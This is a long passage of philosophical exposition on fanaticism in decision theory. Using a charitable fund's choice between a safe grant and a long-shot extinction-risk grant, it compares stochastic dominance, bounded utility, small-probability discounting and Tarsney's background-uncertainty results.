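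The argument works for any probability, and the prize need only be slightly larger than an expected-value maximiser would demand. In the charitable fund's case, the table would have a billion columns, and the distant planet's population would rise in steps of 1,000. The long shot would dominate if it could save more than 10¹² lives, and it could save 10¹⁷. An opponent of fanaticism who accepts stochastic dominance must therefore say that the fund's decision can depend on how many people live on a planet the fund will never reach.

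Wilkinson develops this complaint with an example about ancient India. Suppose that someone who rejects fanaticism is unsure how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley, and that this is unrelated to whether a long shot will pay off. If the uncertainty has the right shape, adding it to both options makes the long shot dominate the safe bet. But the agent knows that if archaeologists resolved the uncertainty, she would judge the long shot no better than the safe bet, whatever they found. It seems absurd for her to prefer the long shot until then. Wilkinson finds this harder to accept than fanaticism.

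### The same chances for everyone

In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk starts from what is good for each person. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one. A rescue boat can certainly reach the small island but has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one, and it cannot go to both. Suppose nobody knows which of the five people is on the small island. If the captain heads there, each person has a 1/5 chance of survival. If the captain heads for the large island, each has a higher chance, 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15, so that choice is better for everyone. Learning who is on which island should not change which choice is better, because it doesn't matter who is saved.

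If the small island has n people, the large one has m, and the probability of reaching the large one is p, the large island is the better choice whenever pm is greater than n. For example, if n is 1,000 and p is 10⁻⁹, the large island needs more than 10¹² people. For each person, the choice affects only their chance of survival, so no one has to weigh a larger prize against a smaller probability. The argument should therefore persuade even people who ignore tiny probabilities in their own lives, provided they would still choose the higher of two chances of survival.

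The fund's long shot mostly concerns people who may never exist, so evaluating it requires a broader principle, which philosophers call anteriority. It says that two prospects are equally good if they give every possible person the same chances of the same lives. Suppose there are a googol possible groups, each of 1,001 happy people. One option creates a single group, chosen at random, for certain. Another has a one-in-a-googol chance of creating all the groups, and otherwise creates nobody. Each possible person has the same chance of existing either way, so by anteriority the two options are equally good. Creating 1,001 happy people for certain is better than creating 1,000 for certain, so the one-in-a-googol chance is also better than creating 1,000 for certain.

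Tarsney rejects anteriority, partly because of a case in which a black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years and humanity can build one of two starships. Two rival theories of physics are equally likely. Design 1 will work only if the first is true, and Design 2 only if the second is. If the first theory is true, the universe also contains millions of other civilisations, whereas if the second is true, humanity is almost certainly alone. Nobody's chances of survival depend on the design, but Design 2 makes it very likely that intelligent life will survive somewhere, and Tarsney thinks it reasonable to prefer Design 2 even at some extra cost. Anyone who agrees also has a reason to doubt separability, since the other civilisations are far beyond humanity's reach.

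### Contradictions at infinity

Russell shows that stochastic dominance and separability contradict each other when prospects can have infinitely many outcomes. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and also tosses a separate bonus coin. W is a St Petersburg game with lives as prizes. X saves one life if the bonus coin lands heads, and one fewer than twice W's result if it lands tails. Y does the reverse. The columns show how many tosses the first coin takes:

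| Game | Bonus heads: 1 | 2 | 3 | Bonus tails: 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

1. X has a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7 and so on. W has the same chances of 2, 4, 8 and so on, so W dominates X. It dominates Y for the same reason.
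2. Imagine one game here and another in a distant galaxy. By separability, W in both places is better than X here and Y there.
3. However the coins land, X and Y together save exactly as many lives as W in both places. Two copies of W would therefore have to be better than something exactly as good as themselves.

Kowalczyk finds a similar contradiction in rescues. Imagine an endless row of people in danger. One option has a 1/3 chance of saving the first person, a 2/9 chance of saving the first two, a 4/27 chance of saving the first four, and so on. Another has a 1/3 chance of saving only the second person, a 2/9 chance of saving only the next two, a 4/27 chance of saving only the four after that, and so on. The first option is better for everyone. It is certain to save the first person, who has no chance under the other option, and it doubles everyone else's chance of survival. But both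 options have the same chances of saving the same numbers of people, so they are equally good if it doesn't matter who is saved.

Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley has the same defect. It assumes that A cannot be better than B if, whatever the answer to some question, A would be no better than B. A fanatic violates this assumption in Tarsney's money pump by preferring the Blue ticket to the Green one, while preferring Green to every prize that Blue could yield. Russell proves that this assumption and stochastic dominance together rule out fanaticism, so Wilkinson's premises cannot all be true.

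It is less clear how much this helps the critic of fanaticism. Kosonen's table has only five columns, and a fanatic can limit separability to prospects with finitely many outcomes. Russell confirms that this limited principle is consistent with stochastic dominance and still supports fanaticism, but doubts that anyone has a good reason to believe it. Separability was attractive because distant events beyond our control seem irrelevant, and that reason applies equally to infinite cases. Barrett adds that the limited principle would hardly ever apply, because nobody can be certain that distant aliens have never played a St Petersburg game.

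Kowalczyk defends the limits by analogy with mathematics. Galileo noticed that the square numbers can be paired one to one with the whole numbers, although they are only some of the whole numbers. Two ordinary tests of whether one collection is larger than another therefore conflict for infinite collections, but people still trust both for finite ones. Likewise, "better" might have several equally good extensions to infinite cases, with fanaticism true under all of them. This is a good answer to the charge that the limits are arbitrary, but it shows only that the infinite cases need not refute the finite principles, not that those principles are true.

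Russell points out that one can instead keep separability in full by denying that gains in one galaxy can always make up for losses in another. If the value of each galaxy has a ceiling, separability and stochastic dominance are consistent, and fanaticism is false. But then, once a distant galaxy has enough happy people, adding more could never make up for a large loss of happy people here.

Barrett leans towards judging a choice only by the difference it makes to what would have happened anyway, and ignoring tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference. On this view, the distant planet doesn't affect the fund's decision. But the view violates stochastic dominance, and Barrett calls this violation its "dirty secret". If the long shot in Kosonen's table had a negligible probability, Barrett would choose the safe bet even though the long shot and the planet together dominate it.

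Barrett argues that since fanatics cannot satisfy all these principles either, the proofs give nobody a reason to abandon a more moderate view. But fanatics fail to satisfy them all only when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, while their opponents already fail with five. Whether this gives fanatics a real advantage depends on whether the finite principles are true in their own right or are merely the consistent part of a mistaken idea.

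### Small differences and a cycle

Someone can reject fanaticism as the term is usually defined and still feel obliged to take long shots. Suppose an agent can either save one person for certain or take a two-in-a-million chance of saving a million. Now suppose a million people already have about an even chance of rescue, and the agent can either save one other person for certain or raise the million's chance by two in a million. Tarsney thinks that anyone who finds it fanatical to gamble in the first case will feel the same about the second, even though no outcome in the second case has a small probability.

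Most real decisions, including the fund's, are of this second kind, so a rule that limits only the weight of improbable outcomes gives the fund no reason to refuse the long shot. Tarsney therefore defines anti-fanaticism more generally. His definition requires that, for some sure improvement and some small probability, the agent always prefers the improvement to shifting that much probability, or less, from any outcome to a better one, however much better.

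Tarsney proves that this general view leads to cyclic preferences. In one example, there are three equally likely states, outcomes are counted in thousands of lives, and the agent's threshold is one in three. That threshold is absurdly high, but a lower one only makes the cycle longer.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 5 |
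| A again | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each step adds one unit in every state and then takes three away from one state, a different one each time. The agent accepts a one-in-three chance of any loss, however large, in exchange for a sure gain of one unit. It therefore prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. If each step takes away four units instead, the agent goes from (4, 4, 4) to (1, 5, 5), then (2, 2, 6), then (3, 3, 3). It prefers each result to the one before, yet ends up with one unit less in every state.

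The proof assumes only that every outcome could be better, that the agent prefers a certain better outcome to a certain worse one, and that its preferences do not form a cycle. It does not use separability or any assumption about how the value of lives adds up. The first assumption fails if some outcome cannot be improved, but it would be odd to believe in such an outcome merely to avoid long shots. An agent with a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ could have no preference cycle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps, which would make it very hard to exploit. Tarsney accepts that this makes the result less troubling but still considers cyclic preferences a serious drawback.

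Barrett's favoured view has a closely related problem. Suppose someone with a threshold of 5% is sure to receive a million dollars. They would pay a little to swap this for an extra 50 dollars and a 95% chance of the million, because a five-point loss of probability is small enough to ignore. With that as the new starting point, they would pay again for another 50 dollars and a 90% chance. But returning to the sure million would restore ten points, which is too much to ignore, so they would pay for that too. Barrett acknowledges that a vague threshold cannot prevent this. Most versions of bounded utility and small-probability discounting avoid such cycles, but Tarsney proves that anyone following those versions must sometimes give up a sure benefit for a tiny shift in probability.

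### A permissive position

Tarsney suggested in 2023 that people who dislike fanaticism should settle for a position between the two extremes, and developed one in 2026. On this view, rationality forbids unlimited fanaticism because of the money pump, general anti-fanaticism because of the cycle, and any plan that another available plan stochastically dominates. It permits an agent to maximise the expectation of any bounded utility function that gives better outcomes higher utility, however high or low the bound. One agent may value lives in proportion to their number up to some enormous total, while another starts turning down long shots much sooner.

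An agent may also have gaps in its preferences. It can then follow expected value in one decision after another without settling in advance where to stop, provided it does not intend to continue without limit. Similarly, someone with anti-fanatical leanings can prefer the safe bet at most of the steps in a long cycle like the one above, and leave open which step to refuse.

The donor with incomplete preferences described earlier risked swapping a literacy project for a health project and then paying a fee to swap back. Tarsney avoids this by treating preferences as intentions about future choices. The donor may give up the literacy project only while intending not to pay to get it back, which doesn't require ranking the two projects. But this protects the donor only as long as the intention lasts, and Tarsney allows agents to change their intentions. He replies that people with complete preferences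 can also end up worse off if those preferences change. A critic may still think that changing one's mind about what is better is different from dropping a plan, and Tarsney himself doubts that rational agents are bound much by their past plans.

Gaps also conflict with the principle about learning behind Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument. Russell's example uses a hike and a show, but a safe bet and a long shot that an agent cannot rank work equally well. Suppose a coin toss decides between them. Under one plan, heads gives the safe bet plus one extra life saved, and tails gives the long shot. Under another, heads gives the long shot and tails gives the safe bet. The first plan stochastically dominates, so the agent must prefer it. But if the extra life is not enough to make the agent prefer the safe bet to the long shot, the agent will have no preference between the plans after seeing either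 result. A permissivist has to accept this, and so is badly placed to use the principle against anyone else.

Fanatics can again reply that the money pump against them needs infinitely many prizes. Their opponents can object that the position allows someone to give up a guaranteed utopia for a one-in-a-googol chance of something better, if the ceiling on utility is high enough.

The position also gives the fund little guidance. Trustees should take the long shot if their utility rises almost in proportion to lives up to 10¹⁷, but may choose the safe bet if it levels off soon after 10¹¹ lives, the number of people who have lived so far. Neither group is irrational. Tarsney thinks uncertainty about the rest of the world removes much of this freedom in practice, because it can make the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominant.

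## Tests of two amended rules: bounded utility and ignoring small probabilities

Someone who dislikes long shots can put a ceiling on utility, which stays within expected-utility theory, or treat small probabilities as zero, which departs from it.

### Why the axioms favour a ceiling

Games with infinite expected utility, like Menger's, conflict with the continuity axiom, as Kosonen (2022) explains in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. Let A be such a game, B a good outcome for certain, and C getting nothing. The agent prefers A to B and B to C, so by continuity some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B. But any mixture with a chance of A, however small, has infinite expected utility and is better than B. A mixture with no chance of A is C, which is worse than B. If utility is bounded, no game has infinite expected utility, so this conflict does not arise.

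The argument works only if the axioms cover prospects with infinitely many outcomes. Someone could also avoid the conclusion by giving every such game a probability of zero. Kosonen replies that probabilities should depend on evidence, and that the trouble a game would cause is not evidence that it doesn't exist. Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves open how high the upper bound on utility should be.

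### A ceiling in numbers

Take the utility function

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/1,000,000)

where x is a number of lives. Each of the first few thousand lives adds about a millionth to utility. A million lives have a utility of 0.63, and no number of lives reaches 1.

Suppose first that the fund counts only the lives its own money saves. Saving 1,000 lives for certain has a utility of 0.0009995. A prize with probability p adds less than p to expected utility, however large the prize is, so the fund prefers the certain 1,000 lives to any gamble with a probability of success below about one in 1,000. The fund would also pay almost nothing to a mugger who has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest. The mugger's best offer is worth a ten-billionth of a life, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a cent at 3,500 dollars a life.

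Now suppose the fund counts everyone who lives from now on, that extinction would leave nobody except those the fund saves, and that humanity is already 99.99% likely to survive. If humanity survives, utility is practically at its ceiling, so 1,000 more lives add practically nothing. They matter only in the 0.01% of cases where humanity dies out, so the safe bet raises expected utility by 0.0001 × 0.0009995, just under 10⁻⁷. Raising the probability of survival by one in ten million adds slightly more, 10⁻⁷. An agent who would refuse any prize at odds of one in 2,000 therefore gives up 1,000 lives for a far smaller increase in the probability of survival.

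The fund's own shift of 10⁻⁹ is still too small, and would be enough only if the risk of extinction were below about one in a million. Strangely, preventing extinction becomes easier to justify as extinction becomes less likely. This is because the safe bet matters in fewer cases and so becomes less valuable, not because the long shot becomes more valuable.

### Costs near the ceiling

With this function, saving 30 million lives has a utility within 10⁻¹³ of the ceiling. The agent is therefore so cautious that it would rather save 30 million people for certain than save eight billion with a one-in-a-trillion risk of saving nobody.

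The caution also affects choices about unlikely prizes. Beckstead and Thomas start with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and change it in steps. The first step gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. Each later step multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. This agent stops when the larger number reaches 100 million, although every step looks well worth taking. Raising it to a billion would add less than 10⁻⁴⁴ to expected utility, while the 0.1% chance of saving one fewer life would reduce it by about 10⁻⁹.

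Events that nobody can change may also decide the matter. Suppose there is a 99% chance that 30 million people had good lives in some past civilisation, and otherwise nobody lived there. One option creates a billion happy people if the civilisation flourished, and the other creates a single happy person if it never existed. The agent chooses the single person, by a factor of about 100,000. (A known number of past lives would make no difference with this particular function, because it would shrink every gap in utility by the same proportion. The trouble is that the size of the past population and the payoff go together.)

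The function has no floor, so an agent who used it for losses would be more fanatical about them than an expected-value maximiser. With a floor, further suffering eventually counts for almost nothing. In a case that Kosonen takes from Beckstead and Thomas, a coin toss leads to many unhappy lives on heads and gives one person a lollipop on tails. Near the floor, an agent may accept vastly more unhappy lives on heads in return for a second lollipop on tails.

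Kosonen's own result concerns planners who rank outcomes by total well-being but put a ceiling on utility. Such planners sometimes choose a prospect that is worse for someone and better for no one. Suppose a coin toss will give 30 million people excellent lives on heads or neutral lives on tails, whatever the planner does. The planner can also let Alice take a gamble on the same coin, in which she gains a great deal on heads and loses a little on tails. The gamble is good for Alice, even allowing for her dislike of risk, and affects nobody else. But her gain would come when utility is already near its ceiling, so the planner gives it little weight, gives her loss full weight, and refuses the gamble. Kosonen proves that if utility has both a ceiling and a floor, cases like this must arise whatever people's attitudes to risk.

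If a defender replaces the million in the formula with 10²⁰, the strange verdicts in all these cases appear only for populations far beyond 10¹⁷, but the fund then takes the long shot after all.

### Four ways to ignore small probabilities

In 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the other amendment, which is to count very small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that rational agents may do this, and Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that they must. Ordinary life offers some support for ignoring small probabilities. Martin Smith points out in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* that someone deciding whether to drive to the shops for a missing ingredient rarely weighs the risk of a fatal crash.

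The proposal needs to specify what it is that has the small probability. Consider two prospects, adapted from Kosonen, with outcomes in lives saved and a threshold of 3%:

| Prospect | State 1 (49%) | State 2 (1%) | State 3 (1%) | State 4 (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

B is at least as good as A in every state and better in state 2, so any sensible rule should favour B.

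**Unlikely outcomes.** The simplest version deletes every outcome with a probability below the threshold and scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100%. Saving 100 lives falls below the threshold under both prospects, so it is deleted. That leaves A with a 50/99 chance of saving ten lives, an expected 5.05, and B with a 49/98 chance, an expected 5. The agent chooses A, which violates dominance. Using the deleted outcomes to break ties does not help, because A and B are not tied.

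This version also depends on how finely one describes outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas ask whether a 50% chance of ten happy years involves one happy outcome or many, since those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. Kosonen suggests treating equally good outcomes as a single outcome. This works unless every level of goodness is improbable, as when the value of a prize depends on exactly where a dart lands.

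**Unlikely states.** An agent who ignores states 2 and 3 finds A and B equal, and can use the full expected values to break the tie in favour of B. But suppose separate coins determine the two prospects. A's coin has a 50% chance of landing heads (ten lives), a 49% chance of tails (none) and a 1% chance of landing on its edge (100). For B's coin, the chances are 49%, 49% and 2%. Every state in which either coin lands on its edge now has a probability below the threshold. If the agent ignores those states, A is worth 5.05 and B is worth 5, so the agent chooses A, although B stochastically dominates it.

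Dividing up the states afresh for each comparison also leads to cycles. Someone draws one of 100 tickets:

| Prospect | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–3 | Tickets 4–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| E | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| F | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

When the agent compares D with E, tickets 1–3 form a single state whose 3% probability is high enough to count, so the agent prefers D by 30 lives to 10. When the agent compares E with F, it ignores ticket 1 and prefers E. When it compares F with D, ticket 1 and tickets 2–3 form separate states that both fall below the threshold, so it prefers F by one life to none. These three preferences form a cycle. Comparing each option with doing nothing, instead of with its rivals, prevents the cycle but brings back the preference for A over B in the original table.

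Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by arranging each prospect's outcomes from worst to best and cutting off both tails. With 3% removed from each end, A and B both have a 48/94 chance of saving ten lives, and the tie-break favours B. This version respects dominance and does not depend on how one divides up outcomes or states. It also scores each prospect separately, so it cannot produce cycles.

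**Ranges of quantiles.** An agent could instead order each prospect's outcomes from worst to best, compare the two prospects percentile by percentile, and ignore the largest differences if they cover no more than 3% of the range. A and B differ only between the 98th and 99th percentiles, so this rule ignores the difference and the tie-break again favours B. This version also respects dominance, but it leads to cycles like Tarsney's, in which the agent repeatedly accepts a large loss in one narrow band of percentiles for a small gain everywhere else.

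The fund's choice explains why nobody has found a version of the rule with all the virtues. Suppose again that the fund counts everyone who will ever live, and that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. Cutting off the tails removes neither survival nor extinction, so the fund still takes the long shot. It takes the safe bet if it ignores the unlikely state in which its grant makes the difference, or the narrow range of quantiles that the grant affects, but both of those versions lead to cycles. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (Cibinel 2023) presents a dilemma of this kind: any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities gives either fanatical verdicts or cyclic preferences, and letting the threshold vary with context does not help.

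### Kosonen's money pump

Cutting off the tails still violates independence, because mixing a gamble with something else can push a serious risk below the threshold. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that those who ignore small probabilities are open to exploitation as a result. With a 3% threshold, a pump from Kosonen's thesis can run like this:

1. The agent holds a ticket with a 94% chance of one dollar and a 6% chance of a coin toss. The toss wins one dollar or loses a million.
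2. The overall chance of losing the million is 3%, which the agent cuts off. The ticket is therefore worth a full dollar.
3. If the toss comes up, someone will offer to cancel it for free. The agent will accept, since nobody wants an even chance of losing a million dollars for the sake of one.
4. With the toss cancelled, the ticket amounts to a 94% chance of a dollar and a 6% chance of nothing. After the cuts at both ends, that is worth 91/94 of a dollar, or about 97 cents.
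5. The agent therefore pays one cent now to prevent the later offer, although refusing both offers would have kept the original ticket for free.

A resolute agent could refuse to pay and then refuse to cancel the toss. That is much harder to defend than the resolution of the gambler with Allais's preferences, who merely sticks to a good chance of five million dollars. This agent must accept an even chance of losing a million when cancelling is free, and the loss could be made as large as one likes. Kosonen acknowledges the possible reply that calling this irrational simply assumes the agent was wrong to prefer the original ticket. But the preference is odd even without an exploiter, because by paying, the agent gives up a free chance to escape disaster.

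### Small risks that add up

Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2016 that ignoring small probabilities goes wrong over a series of choices. Suppose each press of a button pays a dollar and has a one-in-two-million chance of killing the person who presses it. Someone who treats that chance as zero will keep pressing, and after two million presses will probably be dead. Smith and Monton replied that an agent should judge similar choices together. This solves the button case but not Kosonen's pump, where the choices are not similar.

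The same problem arises for groups of people. In another of Kosonen's cases, many operators each have a tiny chance of deflecting an asteroid, and together they would almost certainly succeed. If each operator ignores that tiny chance, nobody tries. If each considers the whole group's chances instead, what one operator should do depends on whether distant strangers face the same choice, even when the operators' chances are independent.

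Ignoring small probabilities can also conflict with what is good for each person. When someone fires into the air at a crowded celebration, each person gets a moment's excitement and faces a negligible risk of being hit. If it is right for each person to ignore that risk, the shot improves everyone's prospects, even though the bullet will probably hit somebody. Kosonen concludes that this conflict does not favour either amendment over the other.

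### Where to put the threshold

The naturalist Buffon set the threshold for ignoring small probabilities at one in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. The mathematician Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. Monton, who thinks the threshold is partly up to the individual, suggests about one in two quadrillion, roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row.

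The first two figures rest on what sensible people disregard. But people may disregard the chance of dying today because they can do little about it. The risks someone ignores when one life is at stake are also a poor guide to the risks a fund should ignore when 10¹⁷ lives are at stake. The choice of figure matters a great deal because the fund's probability of 10⁻⁹ is far below Buffon's threshold, so it would be ignored, but about two million times Monton's, so it would count.

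An agent who ignores probabilities below a fixed threshold can also still be fanatical about those just above it. Bostrom's Pascal, who put the probability that the mugger was honest at 10⁻¹⁶, could keep his wallet by Monton's standard. If he had put it at 10⁻¹⁵, he would have had to hand the wallet over for a large enough promise. Making the threshold vague makes the cutoff less sharp but doesn't remove this problem. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) notes the opposite problem below the threshold, where agents who exclude a state no longer care how likely it is or how bad it would be.

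Some philosophers look for a cutoff that is not a number. Martin Smith proposes using normic risk, which depends roughly on how abnormal an outcome would be given the evidence. Another idea is to ignore whatever one knows will not happen. Kosonen objects to this with an example of two lottery tickets. The first wins a fortune for matching seven numbers, and the second wins a modest prize for matching at least five. Suppose the agent knows that the first ticket will lose but doesn't know that the second will. If the agent learned that five numbers matched, they would no longer know that the first ticket will lose, and would trade the second ticket for the first. The agent foresees this and pays in advance to prevent the trade.

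Bounded utility also requires choosing a cutoff, in this case a ceiling on utility, and the axioms do not favour a million over a trillion. But an agent with a ceiling gives every probability its full weight, and raising the ceiling slightly never turns a worthless chance into an overriding one. Bounded utility is therefore the better amendment for an agent who wants consistent choices, although it leads to strange ones near the ceiling.

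## Calculations that add uncertainty about the rest of the world

If utility has a ceiling, the height of that ceiling can determine whether the fund should take the long shot or the safe bet, and the axioms do not fix the height. Calculations in *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) suggest that the height often makes no difference. Nobody knows how much good and bad the world contains apart from the effects of their own choices. When this background uncertainty is wide enough, the option with the higher expected value can stochastically dominate the other, in which case any rule that forbids choosing a dominated option requires choosing the one with the higher expected value.

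### Dominance as the only requirement

Tarsney proposes that an option is rationally permissible if and only if no available alternative stochastically dominates it. Nearly everyone agrees that choosing a dominated option is irrational, but the claim that rationality requires nothing more is radical. Taken alone, dominance permits some very odd choices. It lets a rescuer prefer a 51% chance of saving ten people to a 50% chance of saving 1,000, because the first option is slightly more likely to save somebody.

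However, dominance can rank some options that expected value cannot. A 10% chance of eternal happiness and a 1% chance of it both have infinite expected value, but the 10% chance dominates, other things being equal.

In *Infinite Ethics 101*, Sempere (2022) finds it absurd to say that one decision is better than another only if it dominates, and would use dominance as a backup when expected values fail. The rescuer's choice makes that objection hard to reject. Tarsney replies that real agents never face such a choice in isolation.

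### Methuselah's box

Suppose Methuselah is the only sentient being who will ever exist. He can have 100 years of happy life for certain, or take a gamble with a 10% chance of 1,500 happy years and a 90% chance of none. The gamble has the higher expected value, 150 years rather than 100, but neither option dominates the other. Tarsney thinks Methuselah may choose either.

Now add a box that will draw a random number after he chooses. He gets that many extra happy years, or that many unhappy years if the number is negative, and unhappy years cancel happy ones. The number comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a peak in the middle and falls away exponentially on both sides. It is centred on zero, and half of all draws lie within about 6,900 years of it. These are Methuselah's chances of reaching various totals:

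| Total of at least | 100 years for certain | 10% chance of 1,500 years |
|---|---|---|
| −20,000 years | 93.30% | 93.33% |
| 0 years | 50.50% | 50.70% |
| 100 years | 50.00% | 50.21% |
| 20,000 years | 6.83% | 6.88% |

The gamble has the better chance at every other level too, so it dominates. Before the box arrived, Methuselah could defend the safe option by saying that it guaranteed him at least 100 years. Now neither option guarantees that, and the gamble makes it more likely than the safe option does.

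To see why, we can pick any total. The safe option lifts Methuselah past it whenever the box alone would have left him up to 100 years short. The gamble has a one-in-ten chance of lifting him past it if the box would have left him up to 1,500 years short. If draws from the box are about equally common throughout that range, the gamble is as good as covering a range of 150 years every time. The comparison is therefore between 150 and 100, the two expected values, even though nobody assumed that Methuselah should care about expected value.

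### What the background must be like

The background's tails must be heavy enough that its probability density falls no faster than exponentially, which limits how much the density can change over a given distance. The background must also be wide compared with the stakes. Tarsney measures its width by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, referred to below as the spread.

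Tarsney proves that one option must dominate another if the ratio of its advantage to its disadvantage exceeds the largest factor by which the background density changes over the range of possible payoffs. Both quantities come from comparing the two options' chances of reaching each level, leaving out the background. For Methuselah's gamble, the chance is higher by 0.1 at every level between 100 and 1,500 years, an advantage of 0.1 × 1,400 = 140. It is lower by 0.9 between zero and 100 years, a disadvantage of 0.9 × 100 = 90. The ratio is 1.56, and the background density changes by a factor of at most 1.16 over the 1,500-year range, so the gamble dominates. Stretching the background brings that factor closer to 1, so any advantage in expected value is eventually enough for dominance.

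A second theorem limits this result. A long shot with probability p can lift the total past a given level in at most a fraction p of cases, however large its prize. A safe bet worth s lifts it past a level near the middle of the background in roughly s divided by the spread. The long shot can therefore dominate only if

p is greater than roughly s / spread

For common heavy-tailed distributions, this threshold is accurate to within a factor of about two. Once the prize is much larger than the spread, increasing it further has almost no effect.

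In Tarsney's examples, the value of the rest of the world follows a Laplace distribution with a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of zero. One option has a 50% chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two people. It has a higher expected value than doing nothing if p is above 0.25, and it stochastically dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.2523. If the option could save 2,000 people instead of two, it would have the higher expected value when p is above 0.00025, but dominance would require a p of about 0.0030, about twelve times as high.

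Defenders of expected utility can accept all this, since their axioms already imply dominance. Buchak's rule for risk-averse agents also respects dominance, so when the long shot dominates, trustees with quite different attitudes to risk must all take it.

### The fund's threshold

The safe bet is worth 1,000 lives, so the fund's threshold depends on the spread. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney considers a spread of at least 10⁹ lives clearly justified and thinks a much larger one may be. With a spread of 10⁹, the threshold is one in a million. Even the hopeful estimate of how much the fund could cut extinction risk, 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, is below that, so the fund may take the safe bet. For a shift of 10⁻⁹ to meet the threshold, the spread would have to be about 10¹² lives.

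In the 2026 book, Tarsney argues that any view which respects dominance must very often rank real options by expected value. Much of the extra uncertainty comes from animals. More than 10²¹ vertebrates have probably lived on Earth, and it is unclear whether their lives were good or bad on balance. If each counts for a ten-thousandth of a human life, together they count for 10¹⁷ human lives. A spread of a thousandth of that total, or 10¹⁴, lowers the fund's threshold to 10⁻¹¹.

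But preventing extinction this century does not guarantee a long future. The last column assumes that it leads to one only 1% of the time:

| Estimate | Cut in extinction risk | Added chance of a long future |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| The fund's assumption | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Hopeful | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

If survival reliably led to a long future, all three estimates would exceed the threshold. With the 1% figure, the cautious estimate falls short, the fund's own assumption is right at the threshold, and only the hopeful estimate exceeds it easily. A 1% chance that the hopeful estimate is right would be enough, since that alone contributes 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, but the margin is narrow given that the threshold may be off by a factor of two. A larger budget would not help, because it raises the threshold and the long shot's probability together.

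Gambles with a much smaller chance of success remain optional. A 10⁻³⁰ reduction in the risk of extinction could dominate saving 100 lives only if our uncertainty about the rest of the world had a spread of around 10³² lives. But on Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future lives, that reduction is worth 10²² lives in expectation, so an expected-value maximiser would have to choose it.

The limit does not always protect people from muggers. Bostrom's Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, or about a 30,000th of a life, and puts the chance that the mugger is honest at 10⁻¹⁶. If he cares about the total value of the world and the spread is 10⁹ lives, his threshold is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so he may refuse. With a spread of 10¹⁴ lives, the threshold is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹, and paying the mugger dominates. A spread wide enough to make the fund take its long shot would therefore also make Pascal pay.

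Tarsney accepts consequences of this kind, arguing that the case for dominance is much stronger than anyone's intuitions about long shots. If a gamble that looks fanatical turns out to dominate, we have discovered a good argument for taking it. This reply is fair as long as the background has the properties the theorems require.

### Independence and heavy tails

The background must be independent of both the agent's choice and its outcome. Suppose the grant could prevent extinction only in a universe that already contained more than the median amount of value. The grant could then never lift the total past any level below the median, whereas the safe bet could, so the grant would not dominate. Some correlation is easy to imagine, since the same facts about biology might determine both how common life is elsewhere and how long humanity is likely to last.

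Humanity's own future isn't independent of whether the grant succeeds, because the grant matters only if humanity would otherwise have died out. But one can count survival and extinction as outcomes of the fund's options instead of as part of the background. If the prize is much larger than the spread, this lowers the threshold by at most half.

If the background followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), the long shot would not dominate however wide the curve was, because the tails thin out too fast. With a standard deviation of 10¹⁴ lives and a 10⁻⁹ probability of success, the long shot would have the better chance of reaching any level down to about 100 standard deviations below the mean. The safe bet would do better below that, but the probability of a world that bad is less than one in 10²⁰⁰⁰. Whether the fund is strictly required to take the long shot can therefore depend on the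 shape of the curve in a region where we will never have evidence, although a trustee might reasonably find near-dominance almost as persuasive as dominance.

Tarsney gives three reasons to expect heavy tails. First, thin tails would require an agent to be enormously more confident in one extreme total than in another that differs by a single life, with no evidence to tell them apart. Second, astronomers know of no upper limit on the size of the universe, and one physically motivated prior gives a volume V a probability density proportional to V^(−5/3), which falls far more slowly than an exponential. Third, an agent who is unsure which distribution is right should average them, and the average has tails as heavy as the heaviest among them.

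These reasons are good, but they cause trouble for expected value. A universe whose size follows that prior has an infinite expected volume. If average welfare could be positive or negative, the total value of the world then has no defined expectation, whatever the fund does. Tarsney's theorems support ranking options by the expected value of the part of the world they affect, but the value of that part may have no defined expectation either. Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* argues that our evidence supports a probability distribution for the future's value that resembles the Pasadena game, whereas Tarsney's theorems assume that each option has finitely many possible payoffs. Tarsney also concedes that an infinite universe would require a theory for comparing infinite worlds, which philosophers do not yet have.

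### Wanting to make a difference

The calculations apply only to agents who care, at least in part, about how much value the world contains. A fund that counts only the lives its own money saves can ignore uncertainty about the rest of the world, so it can choose freely without violating dominance.

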